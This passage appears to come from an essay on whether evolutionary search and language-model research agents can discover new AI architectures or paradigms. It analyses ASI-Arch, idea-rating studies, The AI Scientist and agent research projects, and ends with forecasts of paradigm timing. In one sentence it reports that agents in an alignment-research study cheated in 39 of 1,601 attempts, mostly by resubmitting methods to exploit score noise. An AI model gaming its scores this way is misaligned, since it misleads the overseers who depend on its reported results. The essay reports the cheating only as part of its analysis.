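*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which applies the same kind of search to network design. The paper was first released as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. That comparison overstates the scale of the search, since ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, only slightly more than the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero ran to choose one move.

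The team limited the search to linear attention, a type of network that keeps a table of constant size, as Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks did. They started from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects the table instead of only adding to it. If a simple fast-weight network stores 5 under a key and later stores 7 under the same key, it reads back 12. DeltaNet, when updating at full strength, first looks up the 5 and adds only the difference of 2, so it reads back 7.

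Language models then proposed changes, wrote the code and analysed the results. They could draw on about 150 notes from 100 research papers and on the record of earlier experiments. Two-thirds of a design's score came from its training loss and benchmark results, and one-third from a language model's rating of its quality and novelty. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

One can measure how much selection the experiments supplied. Reducing N candidates to n takes log₂(N/n) bits:

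| Stage | Designs remaining | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 20 million weights | 1,773 | – |
| Beat DeltaNet and passed the quality filter | 1,350 | 0.4 |
| Chosen for testing with 340 million weights | About 150 | 3.2 |
| Beat the comparison designs at that size | 105 | 0.5 |
| Chosen for testing with 1.3 billion weights | 5 | 4.4 |
| Highest average score | 1 | 2.3 |

Narrowing 1,773 designs to 105 therefore took about four bits of information, and selecting the best of the 1,773 took about eleven. Most of this information came from training runs, though the language model's evaluations probably contributed some. The figure of 105 also depends on the budget, because about 1,200 designs passed the first filter but never received the larger test.

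Eleven bits is far less than the 40 that a random search would need for some of AutoML-Zero's simple tasks. It was enough partly because 76% of ASI-Arch's proposals passed the first filter. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the language models' knowledge and DeltaNet's existing code clearly narrowed the search more before any experiment began than the experiments did afterwards.

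The other reason is that selection can accumulate. Picking the best of 10¹² independent designs takes 10¹² tests, which is infeasible at ASI-Arch's average of 5.6 GPU-hours per small test. Picking the best of ten designs, making ten variants of the winner, and repeating this for twelve rounds can give the same 40 bits of selection with only 120 tests. This works only if each partial improvement raises the score on its own. ASI-Arch also built on earlier winners, modifying designs from among its ten best, so the eleven bits understate the selection behind its final winner.

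### How good the designs were

The five finalists' results are more modest than "105 state-of-the-art architectures" suggests. Xu and colleagues report average accuracy on eight benchmarks that had guided the search and six that had not:

| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2, a leading human design | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
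| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |
| Best finalist | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best finalist scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 higher. But the finalist's gain was 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. This gap would be expected if some of the apparent improvement came from selecting lucky results. Random variation between runs can hide a real improvement, as Allen-Zhu's tests at a similar size showed, and it can also produce a false one.

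The finalists processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet during training and needed more memory. All the designs trained on the same amount of text, so with equal computing time DeltaNet could have trained on more. Still, some of what the system learned was probably real. It turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other types of network, and all three improved, one by 2.05 points.

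Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each design idea. About 52% came from the research literature, 38% came from the system's own experiments, and 10% were original. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from experiments rose to 45% and the share of original ideas fell to 7%. Most successful designs used familiar parts, particularly gates, which control how much information passes through, and convolutions. These classifications are rough, but they suggest experiments helped mainly by showing which known ideas to combine.

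*ASI-Evolve* (2026), a later system that also searches for training data and training algorithms, reports the same 1,773 rounds but describes the 105 designs more cautiously, as having surpassed the DeltaNet baseline. There is little sign that the field has adopted these designs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a new search on the same problem and compares its results with three recent human designs, but with none of the 105.

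### A smaller search with stronger models

Liu and colleagues used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The agents shared their results but kept private notes, and a scheduler gave more turns to those whose ideas had worked while still trying the others. People fixed the network's depth, width and other layers, so the agents could change only the memory mechanism. In 80 turns they trained 63 designs, and choosing the best of these took about six bits of information.

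The winner adds a single vector to the memory table of Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026. The vector stores what the remembered values have in common, and the table stores what remains. One agent added the vector, building on a published idea, and two others refined it. A further change updated the table before the vector, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent learned from this result, as the Transformer team did from its ablations, and reversed the order, updating the vector first.

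This comparison was fairer than ASI-Arch's because every design used the same amount of training computation. With 1.3 billion weights, the winner beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, including common-sense reasoning (54.5% against 52.7%) and retrieval from real documents (33.4% against 32.5%). The older Gated DeltaNet scored 53.7% and 33.2% on these two, so the winner beat the best human design by less than a point on each.

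The search did worse without the profiles, without the private notes, or with turns shared equally. Each comparison rests on a single run, so luck may explain part of the differences. The results also depended on the goal, which people had chosen. When the agents had to improve only text prediction, they found a design that was much better on one text benchmark and worse on everything else the team measured.

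### Whether searches can find more than a hundred bits

Byrnes doubts that automated search will be the main way people invent learning algorithms. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that such search suits programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. He says a learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and works by a few simple principles that people can find themselves.

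A critic replied that a search at Google Research, described in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), had already rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that people had written the whole agent except its loss function, and had made sure the possible loss functions included the known one. By his calculation, the search supplied at most 104 bits. That still allows about 2 × 10³¹ loss functions, but it is a small part of a program he guessed would run to thousands of lines.

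AutoML-Zero roughly supports his number. The neural network it rediscovered has 14 instructions. Choosing them from the operations allowed in the larger searches would take about 73 bits, and choosing the memory locations and constants would probably bring the total above 100. Many other programs would do the same job, so the search did not need to find this exact one. However, AutoML-Zero does not fit his description of a search that only adjusts a human design, because Real and colleagues assumed neither a neural network nor gradients.

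DiscoRL is a clearer counterexample. Even a small rule network with 1,000 weights at 10 bits each would contain 10,000 bits. Many settings of those weights would work equally well, so less of that information is useful, but a limit of about 100 bits looks implausible. Gradients let the search learn more from each trial. Picking the best of ten candidates gives at most 3.3 bits, whereas a gradient indicates how to change every weight at once. Byrnes also wrote that he knew of no such search with state-of-the-art results, but on Atari that is no longer true. His point about how much compute these searches need has held up better, since all of them relied on games, small networks or other computationally light tests.

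### The frame that people set

The main criticism of automated search is that it improves designs only within limits that people have set. In 2016, for example, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs. For language, they searched for a better recurrent cell, the part that updates the hidden state, so the search could not have returned a network without recurrence.

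The scoring rule is also part of the frame. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best one known. By that standard, the base Transformer was a discovery in English–German translation but not in English–French. Neither score measured what later made it important.

Jeff Clune argues in *AI-GAs* (2019) for making the search as broad as possible, with algorithms generating AI instead of people designing it piece by piece. His main reason is that Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced human intelligence. This shows that such a search can succeed, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run it. AutoML-Zero, a small step in this direction, searched trillions of programs and got as far as improving on a two-layer network.

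The criticism is also weaker than it sounds, because people work within frames too. The Transformer used neural networks, gradient descent and attention, which all existed already. A search in 2016 that could freely combine attention, convolution and recurrence would have included something like the Transformer among its candidates, and finding it would have counted as finding a new paradigm under the definition used here. But someone would first have had to decide that recurrence was optional, and that decision was a large part of Uszkoreit's contribution.

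Such a search could still easily have dropped self-attention if it kept only the highest scorers, because the team's early versions did no better than recurrent networks. Uszkoreit had reasons to continue that those scores did not reflect.

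## Language models that do machine-learning research

Uszkoreit continued partly because of an argument about computer hardware. A language model's training data includes many such arguments, so it might select an idea before any test score supports it. Developers have built research agents in which a language model reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and decides what to do next, sometimes for days. The evidence on how well these agents propose, select and establish ideas comes mostly from separate studies.

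### Ideas rated before and after testing

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. The researchers wrote research ideas and also reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, dropped the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Its entries were therefore selected by a model from far more attempts than any person had made.

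The same team then paid people to carry out some of the ideas, as they report in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random within a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10:

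| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also had lower final averages, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but only weak evidence that people's ideas were better.

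It also casts doubt on using expert ratings to select ideas. Ratings before and after testing were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the model's ideas, higher excitement ratings before testing tended to go with lower ones afterwards.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let participants change details such as the dataset but not the method itself, a restriction that real projects rarely have. Under the same rule, the Transformer team could have tested attention without recurrence but could not have added multiple heads when the first versions performed poorly. The ideas had to fit into three months, which rules out most candidates for a new paradigm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old.

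### Predicting results without running the experiment

If experts cannot tell from a description which idea will work, a model trained on many past results might do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested this with 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods by their benchmark results. A language model described each idea without its name, date or results. Other models then had to pick which of the two had scored higher on a particular benchmark.

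Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each pair appeared in both orders, and a prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. This makes the scores easy to misread:

| How a model answers | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% |
| Picks one idea at random and sticks to it | 50% |
| Always picks the better idea | 100% |

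Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two main ways. One version learned only to name the winner. The other first learned from a few written explanations and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct prediction. The main test used NLP benchmarks. A second test came from a different research group, and a third used papers from 2024 onwards in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction.

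| Model | NLP benchmarks | Other group's test | Other fields, 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 25.3% | 20.1% | 12.6% |
| Trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Trained to reason, with RL | 71.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | – | 46.0% |

To prevent leakage, the researchers put no idea in both the training and the test data, and they checked the test descriptions by hand for leftover results. To test for shortcuts, they reworded the winning ideas, which made little difference to accuracy. However, most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and one of the RL-trained versions often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" even though the descriptions gave no dates.

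The main test still has a gap because the researchers deliberately drew training and test ideas from the same years. A model could learn from the training pairs which kinds of method had won in, say, 2019 and apply this to test pairs from that year. Someone choosing a network design in 2016 had no such record of that year's winners.

The third test comes closer to real forecasting. The best model scored 49.1% on it, about the same as picking at random and keeping to each pick. That score may slightly understate the model's judgement, because a model that sometimes gives inconsistent answers can score 49% and still be right more often than wrong when it is consistent. The test also changed several things at once, as the fields were new to the trained models and the pairs could include near ties, which the main test left out. It does not fully exclude leakage, because Qwen3 came out in 2025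 and may have been trained on some of the papers.

For new paradigms, average accuracy matters less than accuracy on the few pairs where an unfamiliar approach beats the established one. A model that always picked the approach that usually wins would do well on average but get nearly all of those pairs wrong. Model-written reviews may not correct this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such reviews put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

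### An accepted workshop paper

Some systems attempt the whole research process, including the experiments. The best known is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and academic collaborators. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, writes a paper and reviews it. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the first version cost about $15 per paper. Sakana AI says this version started from a code template supplied by people, such as a program for training a small language model. The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), does not use these templates. It tries several variants of an experiment and builds the next ones on whichever code performed best.

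In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of the project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed the first round of peer review. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

At least one of three papers would be accepted 97% of the time if each had a 70% chance, and 66% of the time if each had only a 30% chance. One acceptance out of three is therefore what we would expect from papers of average or somewhat below average quality for that workshop. None of the three met the standard of the main conference.

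The result shows that an automated system could carry a project from idea to finished paper well enough to satisfy some expert reviewers, which no system could do a few years earlier. Workshop reviewers do not have to judge whether an idea is a good basis for later work, so the result leaves that question open. According to an editorial reproduced by The Point, humans selected the system's most promising outputs, and peer review led the team to tone down its original claims about automating the entire research process.

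### Agents given unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review is too unreliable to measure research ability. It cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

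They instead gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, and asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further money for experiments, and full internet access.

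The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap".

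The agents were better at proposing ideas. Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were disappointing. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

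Dropping an idea after one weak experiment is particularly damaging in a search for new paradigms. An agent that did this would have dropped self-attention, Canon layers and DeepSeek's RL method.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and it recommended rejection every time, for many of the same reasons as the human authors. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer's agreement with the human authors doesn't show that the model could recognise good research despite being unable to do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed just as well.

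Two papers are a small sample, and their authors may have graded more harshly because they knew an AI was answering questions they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw nearly all of the same faults. Both companies have since released stronger models.

### Agents given a score to improve

The same model did far better when the goal was a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other language models. These included agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy), lying under pressure and inventing facts.

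For each behaviour, the agents first surveyed the literature. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers or training on benchmark questions.

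The score for a benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model scores 40% and the trained one 70%, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over all the benchmarks, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%.

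For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which the agents had not trained. None of these methods eliminated the behaviour it targeted.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Choosing the best of 150 supplies about seven bits of selection, compared with two bits for choosing the best of about four human ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a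 direct comparison.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent tried to exploit noise in the scores by submitting the same method again.

Most of the methods were variations on what the agents had read. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used an established family of methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another. In a single test run, removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, so the reading probably helped. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

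In two runs, the researchers pushed the agents away from the usual methods by accepting a proposal only if another model rated it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, with benchmark results at least as good as before. In simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

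Kirgis's agents and Chen's agents used the same underlying model, so differences in basic ability cannot explain why one project failed and the other succeeded. Chen's agents had a fixed goal, a test that took about half an hour, and many chances to recover from a bad idea, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Designing a new architecture falls between these two tasks, because people can score the architecture on existing benchmarks, but those scores may not measure what later makes it important.

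### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies can observe much longer projects than outside researchers can. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

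The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", though still under human supervision. The figure was 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both measures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both also measure how much of the work a model does, so it could score highly on either without having an original idea. Kirgis and colleagues give a reason for caution about such claims. OpenAI publicly credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page safety document for the release does not mention this.

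Anthropic's later figures have a similar limitation. According to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), agents directed by Anthropic employees worked six hours for every human hour by August, and engineers submitted five times as many code changes as six months earlier. Employees spent 22% of their sessions instructing, checking and monitoring agents, up from 10%. These figures show a large change in who does the work, but they don't measure whether the ideas are better.

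None of these studies and announcements reports that a model originated a method that much of the field now builds on. This absence is only moderate evidence about what models can do. The agents are new, and even the Transformer took a few years to become the standard design. Companies may also keep their best methods secret.

### Why these agents do not test text alone

All of the agents used models already trained with RL, and most could also run experiments, so they worked under the text-plus-experiment condition, as AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch did. The model in the 2024 study of ideas came closest to the text-plus-model-review condition because it only read papers and ranked its own proposals, but it too had been trained further after pretraining.

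Chen's successful agents are therefore poor evidence about what pretraining on human writing can achieve. The failures in Kirgis's study are more relevant, because even with RL and hundreds of hours of computing time, the agents could not tell a weak idea from a weak test of a good one. Their first hypotheses are more favorable evidence, since the agents used published work to reach roughly the same starting points as the authors, before the decisive experiments. RL may also have helped them form those hypotheses.

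The agents' weights also stayed fixed while they worked, a difference from human researchers that Byrnes emphasises. Each of Chen's agents began every attempt in a fresh session and relied on a file of notes about what it had tried. Removing the shared forum from a single run lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%, so the notes and forum did carry some information forward. But these projects lasted two days and used concepts already in the literature, so they hardly test Byrnes's claim about building new concepts over years.

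The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work from November in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and other universities let a model alter its own weights. They gave the model, which has 27 billion weights, a set of graded mathematics problems and a programming environment without training tools. It could test each change up to 20 times before submitting it. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Of the eight sessions reported under the main procedure, three ended in a submitted edit and five in a withdrawal. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

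Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would in continual learning. It is also unclear whether the model learned anything. In related work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably brought out mathematical ability the model already had, as random rewards seem to have done for Qwen. No known study has replicated the Illinois result.

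### A narrower literature to learn from

Agents that follow the dominant literature depend on how varied that literature is. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted ten keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention across keywords each year. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets nearly all of it. It was roughly flat until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, the share of papers about AI grew from 40% to more than 55%. Of 919,000 recorded moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI.

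The researchers also tried to count ideas by tracking nouns. They counted a noun as active once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years below that level. New nouns became more common after AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number of active nouns rose towards a ceiling and later fell below it, much more steeply after the Transformer. The number has recently begun to fall again, but Lu, Bao and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

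Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas. "Attention" was already a common noun when it became the basis of the Transformer, so this method could have missed the most important new idea of the period. The cause is also uncertain, because investment and computing power grew at the same time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the wording of randomly chosen papers and also found that computer science was becoming less varied. But that decline was nearly linear, began well before 2022 and slowed slightly after 2021, which fits less easily with a sudden break caused by one invention.

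Kuhn would expect some narrowing in normal science, and it can be efficient. Lu, Bao and colleagues accept this, but they worry that the next breakthrough will have to combine ideas missing from the current one, and that researchers are letting those ideas die out.

This can affect a language model too, because neglected ideas become a smaller share of its corpus as the field publishes more. The corpus does keep old papers after researchers have stopped reading them, so a model's training data today can still include Schmidhuber's work from the 1990s. But suppose a field has 10,000 papers, 10% of them about alternatives to the main approach, and then publishes 40,000 more, only 2% of them about alternatives. The number of papers on alternatives grows from 1,000 to 1,800, but their share falls to 3.6%. A model that suggests approaches in proportion to these shares will suggest an alternative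 about once in 28 attempts, or about once in 700 at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

Developers can correct for this by raising the temperature or by demanding novelty, as Chen's team did. Experiments that nobody has run are harder to make up for. When researchers abandon an approach, they stop publishing comparisons of it with others at larger sizes and with better training methods. A model can still propose the approach, but its evidence on whether the approach works may be ten years old and come from networks a thousandth of the current size. To choose well between that approach and the latest version of the Transformer, the model would need results that are not in its corpus.

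## What the answer means for forecasts of AI capability

If language models are poor judges of untested approaches, people will have to do most of the work of finding the next paradigm. How much this would slow AI progress depends on two things forecasters disagree about: whether more capable systems need a new paradigm, and how soon somebody would find one.

### Researchers who expect a different kind of system

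Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. According to IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He concludes that the physical world is harder for machines than language, because most of what happens in the world is less predictable than text.

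LeCun left Meta to build world models, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. LeCun's design, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts that instead of every pixel or word, as the news site Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. For a falling cup, it would predict that the cup hits the floor but not the exact reflections on its surface. A robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen.

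The driving example is weaker evidence against learning from text than it seems. Waymo's systems learn from driving, and the same article reports that they have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, so experience has not closed the gap with the teenager either. The teenager also starts with years of practice at seeing and moving. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, published by Kiến Thức, describes a comparison by LeCun that allows for this. A typical large language model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so counting bytes exaggerates how much the child learns.

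LeCun grants that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and machine-learning research consists largely of those two things. He could therefore be right about robots even if language models turn out to be good at inventing their own successors.

LeCun expects human-level AI to remain within deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued for explicit symbols and rules. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that models with fixed weights can build up new concepts, expects a larger departure from deep learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the human brain. A fairly small genome specifies it, and humans invented farming, science and computers with the same basic brain design, which didn't have to be changed for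 each task.

Byrnes guesses that a system of this kind could train to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. He thinks such AI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but has little confidence in the numbers. The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient learner is possible, though not about how hard one is to find, and the hardware estimate depends on disputed views about what the brain computes. Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found the idea already by pointing out that wheeled suitcases were invented late and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but he concedes that very profitable ideas seldom go unnoticed for long.

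Different results would count against each of these views. If a system built on a language model learned to control an unfamiliar vehicle after a few hours of practice, that would count against LeCun's view. Byrnes predicts, for example, that language models will never found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help, so a language model that did this would count against his. If a neural network reached human-level reasoning with no symbolic component, Marcus would have been wrong.

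### What the departing researchers are building

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a more moderate claim. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now back in the age of research, "just with big computers". On this view scale still matters, but adding more of it is no longer enough. Several researchers have left large laboratories to pursue alternatives:

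| Researcher | Former employer | New company | What it is betting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta | AMI Labs | World models that predict the results of actions |
| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | New approaches beyond current language models |
| Jerry Tworek | OpenAI | Core Automation | Models that keep learning while in use |

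Silver's plan builds directly on the programs that learned Go and chess by self-play. In an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his co-founders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the learning rule DiscoRL. Ineffable Intelligence will have to find substitutes for the fixed moves and automatic scores that games provide.

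Richard Sutton, who wrote about the "era of experience" with Silver, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

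The $1.1 billion Silver raised is weak evidence that he is right. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that rounds of this size have become common for elite AI researchers, even before they have a product. Many people at the companies Silver and Sutskever left also disagree with them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way. If larger training runs keep producing steady gains for several more years without an important new method, that would count against Sutskever's description of the field.

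### How long a successor might take

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should not expect much delay. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last.

To get numbers from the rule, suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between one paradigm and the next. If t years have passed, the chance of waiting more than s further years is

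t / (t + s)

This is because a longer wait would mean that less than t/(t + s) of the whole interval is over, and every fraction is equally likely. The Transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of waiting more than three further years is 9/12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. The result depends heavily on which landmark one starts from:

| If the missing idea is as deep as | Years since then | Chance within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Years until it reaches 50% |
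|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 0.7 | 2 |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 | 9 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 | 16 |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 | 59 |

Alexander uses the two middle rows, which fit LeCun and perhaps Marcus. Byrnes's "very different learning algorithm" might belong in the last row. Alexander remarks that believers in language models expect human-level AI to take about the same three to five years. But he is comparing his 25% point with, presumably, their central estimates. His own central estimates are nine and sixteen years, which would be a considerable delay.

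The formula uses only the latest landmark and ignores how often earlier ones came. Suppose instead that landmarks arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate. If n of them have appeared in T years, a standard calculation puts the chance of none in the next s years at

(T / (T + s))ⁿ

With n = 1 this has the same form as the Lindy formula. Since 1967 Alexander's list has two landmarks at least as deep as the Transformer (modern deep learning and the Transformer itself), which gives a 9% chance of another within three years. Since 2010 the list has three landmarks of any depth, which gives 40%. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so the 25% is better read as a rough middle value than as a measurement.

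The assumption about today's place in the interval is also doubtful. In 1976, nine years after multilayer networks, the same rule would have given a 25% chance of a successor within three years, but modern deep learning was still 34 years away. In 2009, one year before modern deep learning arrived, it would have given 7%. These misses do not refute the rule, because it is meant to be right only on average, but they show that it gives little information about any particular year.

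Alexander thinks the true wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI itself will soon contribute. More researchers help less if most of them work on the same approach, and the study of 7.2 million computer-science papers found that attention became more concentrated after 2017. The next idea as deep as the Transformer may also not be the one that human-level AI needs. If it had an even chance of being the right one, the 25% would roughly halve.

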